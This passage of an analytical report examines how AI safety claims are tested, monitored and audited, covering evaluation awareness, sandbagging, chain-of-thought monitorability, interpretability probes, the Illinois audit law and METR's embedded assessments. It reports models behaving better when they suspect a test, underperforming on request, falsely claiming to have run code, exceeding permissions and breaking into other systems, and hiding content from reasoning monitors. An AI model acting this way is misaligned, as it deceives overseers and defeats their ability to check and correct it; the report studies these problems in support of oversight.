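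Monitoring caught the fault quickly, but the fault was conspicuous, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The account gives no figures for the signals staff were watching, so outsiders can't judge how small a change staff would have noticed. If the update had instead made the model slightly more likely to give a wrong drug dose, few users would have known enough to complain.

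OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. The tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs. The second change is more useful for faults nobody has thought to test for, because it gives more weight to experts who sense that something is wrong before they can measure it.

### Monitoring models and agents in use

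Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must monitor their most capable models after release, mainly to find out whether a risk has become unacceptable. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Companies must take the list into account but can choose other methods.

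They also have to give independent evaluators free access to the released model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Models that count as similarly safe to an older one are exempt. If evaluators follow the company's disclosure rules, the company can't retaliate against them and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access could be the most valuable part of the Code's monitoring rules, because outsiders may look for problems that the company's staff haven't considered.

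Privacy limits what developers can look for. The Code suggests logging methods that protect users' privacy, and Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so that staff can read a description of each sufficiently large group without reading the conversations. Such a system could well reveal a widespread problem like sycophancy. It is much less likely to reveal one person planning an attack, whose conversations won't form a large enough group. Finding that person requires screening individual conversations, which is more intrusive. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations, so nobody can search them later for a newly discovered fault.

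AI agents are even harder to monitor. An agent might read an invoice, update a supplier's bank details and make a payment. Each step looks normal, and only someone who examines the whole sequence will notice that the invoice was fake. Mirto and colleagues point out that agents can also drift without any update, because they store memories and the work around them changes. Two offices that installed the same version could have agents that behave differently a year later.

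Researchers have paid little attention to monitoring after release. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and found that 105 concentrated on behaviour and only 14 on whether a system stays valid over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, but screening errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference. The counts don't measure the papers' quality. Mirto and colleagues recommend updating the evidence after deployment instead of relying on tests from before release.

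Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't observe most of the models' use because a downloaded copy runs on someone else's computer and normally sends nothing back. They can still search forums and malware, and pay people who report faults, but they have no conversations to analyse and can't count how often something goes wrong. They also can't undo a release. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on its own servers, but the maker of an open-weight model could only publish a corrected version and hope that people switched to it.

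Open weights do have one advantage for monitoring. A downloaded model stays the same unless the person who downloaded it changes it, so a hospital that builds a tool on one doesn't have to watch for changes made by the model's developer. It still has to watch for changes in its patients and diagnoses, possibly without the developer's help.

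## Which safety claims can testing not establish?

Tests can prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to or never will. For example, a model that finds and exploits an unknown software flaw has the ability to do so, provided the answer hadn't leaked into its training data. Even a thousand failed attempts would only make the ability less likely, because the next attempt might succeed with better instructions or more computing power.

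Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers often conclude that a model can't do something because their testers couldn't get it to, without stating the assumption behind that inference. For a model that might cause harm on its own, the inference is sound only if the testers got close to the model's "true limit", and it is unclear how anyone could show that they had.

Claims about what a model will never do are even harder to establish by testing. The claim "This model has no hidden objective" covers every situation the model could meet, including those nobody thought to test. The statistical limits on rare failures also apply to such claims, and those limits assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use.

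### A hidden objective and a clean record

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a model that conceals an objective during tests leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective. An official who has only that record can't tell the two models apart.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If each test had a 50% chance of exposing one, ten clean tests would lower that chance to about 0.01%. But if one in five such models recognises every test and behaves well in it, the chance after ten clean tests is still 2.2%, and a thousand more clean tests would barely reduce it.

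Testing was still worthwhile in this example, since 2.2% is much better than 10%. Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests can't verify the absence of a hidden objective, but regulators rarely get proof of anything. How much their argument matters depends on how likely it is that a model can recognise tests and reliably hide its objective, which is a question for experiments.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often enough to support narrower claims, such as limits on bias between demographic groups or robustness to specified kinds of input. The scan tool's 95% is one such claim. They also respond to the objection that aviation and medicine manage well enough with tests and safety cases. They argue that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions these products meet, whereas nothing comparable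 limits what people ask of a general-purpose model.

### Do laws ask for proof of absence?

Seth and Sankarapu say that governments increasingly demand evidence outsiders can't check. They support this with an inventory of 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary codes, a UN resolution, developers' own frameworks and a California bill that the governor vetoed. For each, they compare the access an outsider would need to check the safety claims with the access outsiders have. They use five levels:

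- **Behavioural:** put questions to the model and read its answers.
- **Outside the box:** read the developer's documentation as well.
- **Grey-box:** see some of the model's internal data, such as its activations (the numbers it computes as it works).
- **White-box:** get the full weights, the training data and the training process.
- **State-embedded:** inspect with a government's legal powers.

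Outsiders' access here means what four leading evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument is green if that access is enough for checking, amber if negotiated access could close the gap, and red if checking would require access that no independent evaluator has at scale.

Sixteen instruments come out amber and three red. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is part green and part amber because it mostly sticks to claims that behavioural tests can support. The UN resolution gets no colour. (The text mentions four red rows, but it seems to count the vetoed bill twice.)

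The colours depend heavily on judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. One of those four is California's SB 53, which they describe as having no civil penalties, although it allows fines of up to $1 million. They list the same access level for SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but colour SB 53 red and Article 55 amber.

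In a sensitivity test, a gap remained in 17 of the 21 even after the five most debatable amber rows were moved to green for narrower claims. But every version of the coding assumes that these instruments call for claims about hidden properties, so the test can't show whether that assumption is right.

SB 53 requires developers to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, and such a summary can probably be meaningful even if the developer can't rule out hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu infer that it can't, but a developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would prevent one even if the model had a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu correctly reply that the second argument, known as a control argument, holds only as long as the safeguards do. However, testers can check whether the safeguards hold by deliberately attacking them.

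Some developers do claim that a problem is absent. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned across all its behaviour without the company knowing. Alignment tests are only one of its four grounds. The others are its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and a review of how it trained the models in question. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, because a model can't change its training history by behaving well in a test. But the experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models weren't hiding misalignment either.

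### How often do models recognise a test?

Some evaluation awareness is easy to see, because the model writes that it suspects a test. In April 2026, Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview, using a tool that turns activations into short text descriptions. The company first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing. It then looked for descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

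The table compares the results with two later figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. One is from cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a critique of that model's system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model). The other is a test result reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's research.

| Model | What researchers counted | Share |
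|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Turns in automated audits with signs of awareness | 7.6%, and another 9.4% unclear |
| Mythos Preview | Turns in real coding sessions inside Anthropic | About 0.3% (7 of 2,700) |
| Mythos 5.1 | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | 35% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Episodes of one test before release in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |

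These figures don't show a rise from 7.6% to 96%, because some count turns, which are single replies, and others count transcripts, which contain many replies. Only the 35% and 43% figures count the same thing. The methods are also imprecise. When Anthropic checked its April results with a second technique, the two sets of results agreed only weakly.

In the April audits, awareness was especially common in scenarios where the model faced shutdown or had a lot of autonomy with high stakes. Those are the situations where regulators most want to know how a model behaves. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others. This is only mildly reassuring, because the scenarios differ in many ways besides how realistic they look.

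*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. This left the developer without that verdict as evidence.

### Does awareness change what they do?

To measure how awareness of being tested affects a model, researchers have to change that awareness and keep everything else the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which Hua and colleagues did this by intervening on a model's activations. Reducing the model's awareness brought its outputs closer to how it behaves in use, so the ordinary test in that experiment had given a distorted picture of its behaviour.

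It is less clear how large the distortion is in current models. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader who learns that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts can't judge how it distorted the results.

An informal experiment instead raised models' awareness of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Fable 5.1, the previous version, cheated almost as often with the line (53%) as without it (57%).

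If the result for Fable 5.2 held generally, a test that a model recognised would reveal only about a fifth of its cheating. But peralice calls the work very tentative, did it in a couple of days, and chose a line that had made a marked difference in earlier experiments. The model may also have read the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. On the other hand, Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some runs without the line, in which case 34% underestimates how often it would cheat in real use.

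Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Mythos 5.1 reports an examination of activations from an early version of the model. In some cases, the model appeared to treat a harmful request as an artificial test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. A regulator therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the test result.

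### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research from December 2025, reports that models could sometimes do this when told to. AISI had no evidence at the time that they did so spontaneously.

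Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in Mythos 5.1. It took a random sample of 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and had another model rate each for sandbagging on a scale up to 10. None scored above 1. By the rule of three, recognisable sandbagging probably affects less than 0.6% of the chemical and biological transcripts and less than 1% of the cybersecurity transcripts.

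Evaluators may not recognise deliberate underperformance, because a plausible wrong answer looks the same whether it is intentional or a mistake. They could learn more by comparing the model's test scores with its performance on harmless work that needs similar skills. A model that routinely fixes difficult laboratory protocols for paying customers, but fails easy ones in a safety test, would deserve a closer look. Anthropic says its alignment assessment "may be fooled by a sufficiently clever model".

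### Written reasoning as evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. That reasoning could reveal a difference between two models that act identically in a test. A written plan to deceive is strong evidence of a problem, but finding no such plan is much weaker evidence that there isn't one. The paper calls the method imperfect and warns that it might be fragile.

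The method's prospects have changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems* used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might degrade. By December, AISI had measurements, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

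One of these properties is how much a model has to write down to solve a hard problem. AISI's researchers tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes. This result weakens the argument that a model can't plan anything complicated without leaving a written trace, although solving a contest problem isn't the same as planning to deceive someone.

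The researchers also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures on how often models omit such content in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to conceal.

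Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), found that better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that later training by trial and reward can increase its control over what it writes. The study calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that monitoring will become harder as models grow more intelligent.

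Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. In all three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, the training made it more useful. Regulators and investors could reasonably ask a company that relies on written reasoning in its safety case whether it has tried similar training, and what happened.

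### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, so they could in principle distinguish two models that have behaved identically. One of their simplest tools is the linear probe, a formula they fit to a model's activations to separate, for example, honest answers from deceptive ones. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

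That error rate is low enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but too high for a verdict on a model, since a million honest answers would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The researchers could calculate the rate only because they knew which answers were deceptive. Nobody has such labels for a hidden objective that may not exist, so nobody knows how often a probe would miss one.

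Seth and Sankarapu also cite an experiment in which teams competed to find a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the model's data, although some of that advantage may have come from having the data.

Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into many components that people can try to label. They have done worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and in one study they did worse than random baselines.

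Cases where the truth is known from another source can help show whether a tool works. In one session, the early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a game and reported that the new strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs. Anthropic's tool for describing the model's activations indicated that it "never actually ran it". The session had no means of running code, so the description was right. Anyone could have caught this false claim without the tool, but if the tool proved right in many such cases, regulators would have a reason to trust it where they can't check.

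Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which developers give outside evaluators three kinds of internal evidence about a specific claim: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The evaluator would repeat all three on secure hardware and publish the outcome even if the evidence failed. Current secure hardware could handle the simpler parts for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set for the largest models.

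The proposal addresses only part of the problem they describe, because a claim qualifies only if the evaluator can check it on a set of test cases. Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden objective wouldn't qualify. They accept that if the trial fails, governments should ask for more modest claims instead of settling for weaker proof. Evaluators would also need access to a model's internals, which current voluntary agreements seldom provide, though assessments embedded within developers might.

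### Comparing tests with use

The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves better in tests than in use is to monitor it in use. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 at work inside the company, the model got around a restriction or exceeded its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, apparently to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no sandbagging or long-term deception.

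The low rate is useful evidence about everyday work, which was most of what the model did. Such work seldom gives a model the chance to cause a disaster or avoid a shutdown, so the rate is weak evidence about how it would behave in those situations. A fair comparison would match test scenarios with real ones of similar stakes, but there may be very few real ones to use. The comparison would also fail to detect a model that behaves well whenever it suspects monitoring, whether in a test or in real use.

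A model can also be misled about whether its surroundings are real, as in the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic has since added audit scenarios that test whether a model will act harmfully after concluding that its surroundings aren't real. Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in these scenarios significantly less often than Mythos 5.

These scenarios suggest the claim that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, which is easier to test than the claim that it has no hidden objective. Evaluators could raise or lower the model's awareness and measure the difference in behavior, as Hua and peralice did. One large difference would refute the claim, but finding only small differences, even in many tests, wouldn't prove it.

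## What does an outside audit or certificate add?

An outside auditor could check whether a developer followed its own rules, whether it reported its test results correctly, or whether its system is safe. The audits and certificates available to AI developers today mostly cover the first question.

For the scan tool, an auditor could compare the test plan with the dated logs to see whether staff followed the plan, and recount the outputs to find the 20 missing scans. To judge whether the tool is safe, the auditor would also need data from other hospitals and a view on how many missed patients are acceptable. An auditor can collect the data, but has no special authority on what number is acceptable.

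Safety is even harder to certify for a general-purpose model, because behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective. An auditor can much more easily support a narrower conclusion, for example that the developer ran the tests it described and counted the failures correctly.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to make developers of the most capable models hire outside auditors. Large developers must hire them every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The duty to follow a published safety framework starts on the same day, so an auditor who begins work in January 2028 will have almost no record to examine.

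Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Cooley (2026) describes it as verifying the "actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a check on compliance with the law's framework requirements. The law itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is closer to Morrison Foerster's description. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. The duty to report serious incidents to the state is in Section 15, so a developer could report an incident late and still get a clean audit.

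Section 10 does give an auditor a reason to look at test results, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. An auditor who takes that seriously will compare the published summaries with the original scores. But the law only requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and no one has written such standards for frontier models yet. It also doesn't specify whether the auditor must reach limited or reasonable assurance.

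The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable when the material includes trade secrets or security details, but they make it hard to recalculate a score from thousands of transcripts.

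The law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. However, the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year.

The auditor's report must contain:

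- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them
- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature

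Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those same concerns allow. The law doesn't give the auditor a right to object to the redactions.

State officials don't automatically see the full report either. The developer sends them the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, they get it "with redactions". But the law also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could probably demand one during an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate, and the best reason might be in the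 redacted text.

### What does "substantially complied" mean?

The law doesn't define "substantial compliance". Suppose a developer kept 39 of the 40 commitments in its framework. That sounds like substantial compliance, unless the broken commitment was to let outsiders test its most capable model before release. The auditor would have to describe that failure as a material deviation, so the public may hear about it even if the overall conclusion is favourable.

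When a commitment is vague, such as a promise of "appropriate testing", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate or accept the developer's view. The IAASB's standard for assurance work requires criteria to be reliable, meaning that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent conclusions in similar circumstances. A strict auditor could refuse to give an opinion on "appropriate testing" for that reason. This would pressure developers to write precise commitments, although they could also look for a less strict auditor.

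The developer can also loosen a threshold shortly before a release, as it can under the EU's Code of Practice. It has 30 days to publish the change with a justification, and the auditor would then check whether the developer followed the new threshold.

Even when a threshold is fixed, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reached this view after seeing a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive unpublished data. If people with that much information can't say confidently whether a model crossed a threshold, an auditor will struggle to say whether the company complied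 with a rule that depends on it.

Companies may also not want audit reports to be too clear. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that the reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation, and suggests reviewing how legal privilege applies to the audit. Auditors who want to be rehired therefore have some reason to word their criticism mildly.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

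Many companies already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 to show investors and customers. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. Private certification bodies check companies against the standard and issue certificates that normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

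The company first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It then assesses its risks, considers how its systems could affect people, carries out internal audits and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. One control requires the company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and what criteria it uses.

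For the scan company, the certification auditor would look for a written validation procedure and for records that staff use it. The standard doesn't set a minimum sensitivity, so the certificate doesn't show how well the tool works. The international rules for certification bodies reflect this limit by barring a company from using a management-system certificate on a product in a way that implies the product itself is certified.

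A certificate is still useful, because a company that has to name the person responsible for each risk and keep records of its mistakes will probably make fewer careless ones. But it doesn't prevent every mistake. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, but one of the break-ins by its models during cybersecurity evaluations went unnoticed from January until August 2026.

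An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover one office or product line and not the tool on sale, so a buyer should check the scope printed on it. The standard isn't harmonised under the EU's AI Act, so a certified provider gets no presumption that it complies with the law.

### Four levels of assurance

A certificate or audit report would be easier to interpret if it showed how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that are meant to indicate this. At the lowest level, called limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks and rely heavily on what the company provides. At level two, they spend months, interview staff, examine how the company is run as well as its models, and verify more of what the company tells them.

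At levels three and four, the auditor has continuing access and relies much less on trusting the company. A level-four conclusion should hold even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor, which could make it suitable for agreements between rival states. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a starting point for frontier developers generally and level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They don't think the higher levels are achievable yet.

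The levels would discourage companies from presenting a three-week review as a full investigation. But they only describe how thorough the work was, and different readers need different claims checked. A hospital would learn nothing about medical advice from a level-two audit of a company's protection against theft.

The value of an audit also depends on how quickly its conclusion goes out of date. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards and developers keep changing the models. Assurance about governance lasts much longer, since committees and reporting lines change less often. They cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three between annual audits. An annual audit like Illinois's therefore suits governance, but its findings about the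 models can easily be out of date.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is an example of what outsiders can learn from a document alone. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR examined the argument in Anthropic's August risk report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. They read the internal version, including passages Anthropic removed before publication. They had no access to the company's models, logs or systems for this review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight".

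Anthropic didn't use its power to veto or redact the review. METR says it made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments and that none of its conclusions changed.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic having shown that its training or safeguards were effective. That basis could soon disappear, as Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". If the next model is much more capable, METR's agreement about the July models will be weak evidence that the new model's risk is also low.

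METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious weakness, because a review provides little evidence if it would probably have reached the same conclusion whether the risk was high or low. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If reviewers would conclude that the risk is low 95% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a favourable review lowers the investor's estimate only to about 16%.

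The most useful finding for outsiders may be about what Anthropic left out of its public report. Examples in the internal version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Nobody could have discovered this from the public version. METR published the review six days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, so investors could take it into account.

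Reviews can also lead a developer to improve its argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating research. METR later published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A better-supported report is easier to check, but correcting it doesn't make the models safer.

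### Evaluators inside the company

Outside assessors can learn whether a monitoring system works by attacking it, but not by reading a report about it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning one in which outsiders work with access like an employee's. The paper comes from a group led by GovAI, a research organisation.

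METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out another at OpenAI that summer, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their researchers worked on site for six days, but they couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site isn't enough if evaluators lack time or access to the right systems.

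Both companies have since made broader arrangements. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Its six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models.

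| | Illinois audit, from 2028 | METR's October review | METR inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Compliance with Section 10 | Anthropic's argument about misalignment | Risks from Anthropic's models | Agreed with each organisation |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | One internal report | Like an employee's | Within the agreed scope |
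| Developer's power over the text | Can redact | Could redact or veto, but did neither | Can require narrow redactions, but can't veto | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Who publishes | The developer | METR | METR | The assessors |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. This improves on the terms of the October review, but a company may still be able to remove the evidence for a conclusion it can't suppress.

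METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

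Readers of such a report at least know how much is missing. But they can't check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who accepts the conclusion relies largely on METR's reputation and judgement.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection applies less to simpler facts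 that an embedded evaluator can establish now, such as whether a monitoring system covers every agent.

### What GovAI's researchers recommend

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover, at a minimum, how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what restrictions they place on those agents, and whether the models are aligned. They also want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refuses a request for more information should give the evaluators a specific reason.

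They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would also publish its response to the recommendations and report on its progress.

Serious concerns that the company doesn't resolve should go to its board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency. Giving evaluators access isn't enough, because an evaluator who finds a dangerous fault the day before a release can write about it, but the company can release the model anyway.

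In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could only say so publicly.

Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That rule doesn't cover friendships, and the field has so few experts that strictly banning them might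 leave hardly anyone to do the evaluations.

Despite these ties, METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic more than once. The ties could still affect which problems METR looks for or how much benefit of the doubt it gives Anthropic, and readers couldn't tell from its published reports.

### Who should pay the auditor?

A randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provides strong evidence that the way companies hire auditors can corrupt audit reports (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state required heavily polluting plants to have an audit every year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

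The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technicians revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

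Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring auditors who were more honest. Because the changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

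### How far does the result apply to AI?

In the Illinois audit, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is the arrangement the trial set out to change. The payment is not allowed to depend on the results, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has an incentive to report favorably. METR, by contrast, has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models. It depends on developers for access, which may be as valuable to an evaluator as a fee.

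Illinois could copy most of the new system. The law already makes large developers share the cost of administering it, so the legislature could add audit fees to that charge and let the state agency assign the auditors. Random assignment would be less effective than in Gujarat, because few organisations are competent to audit a frontier developer and many of their staff know each other.

Repeat checks would work well for the parts of an AI audit that someone else can reproduce. If an auditor misreported 10 of 50 test results, a second team that reran 10 chosen at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one error. The team would need access to the same version of the model and the original settings and scoring rules. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' report that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access.

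Much of an AI audit isn't reproducible in the way an emissions test is, where two technicians can put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the readings with a legal limit. Experts who read the same safety case may honestly disagree about whether the risk is low. Changing who pays them would reduce the temptation to please the developer, but it wouldn't show which of them was right.

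Gujarat's plants probably cut their emissions because an accurate report could bring penalties from a regulator with the power to close them. In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined at most $1 million for a first violation, and the regulator receives a copy of the audit that the developer has redacted.

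## Do documented processes lead to systems that work as claimed?

Documented processes sometimes lead to systems that work as claimed. Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from American meat plants, where the government measured contamination before and after it required the plants to write safety plans. Researchers and auditors have since checked AI hiring tools, medical devices and frontier developers, and found companies that had probably ignored the rules and faulty systems whose makers seem to have followed them.

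### Why regulators ask for plans

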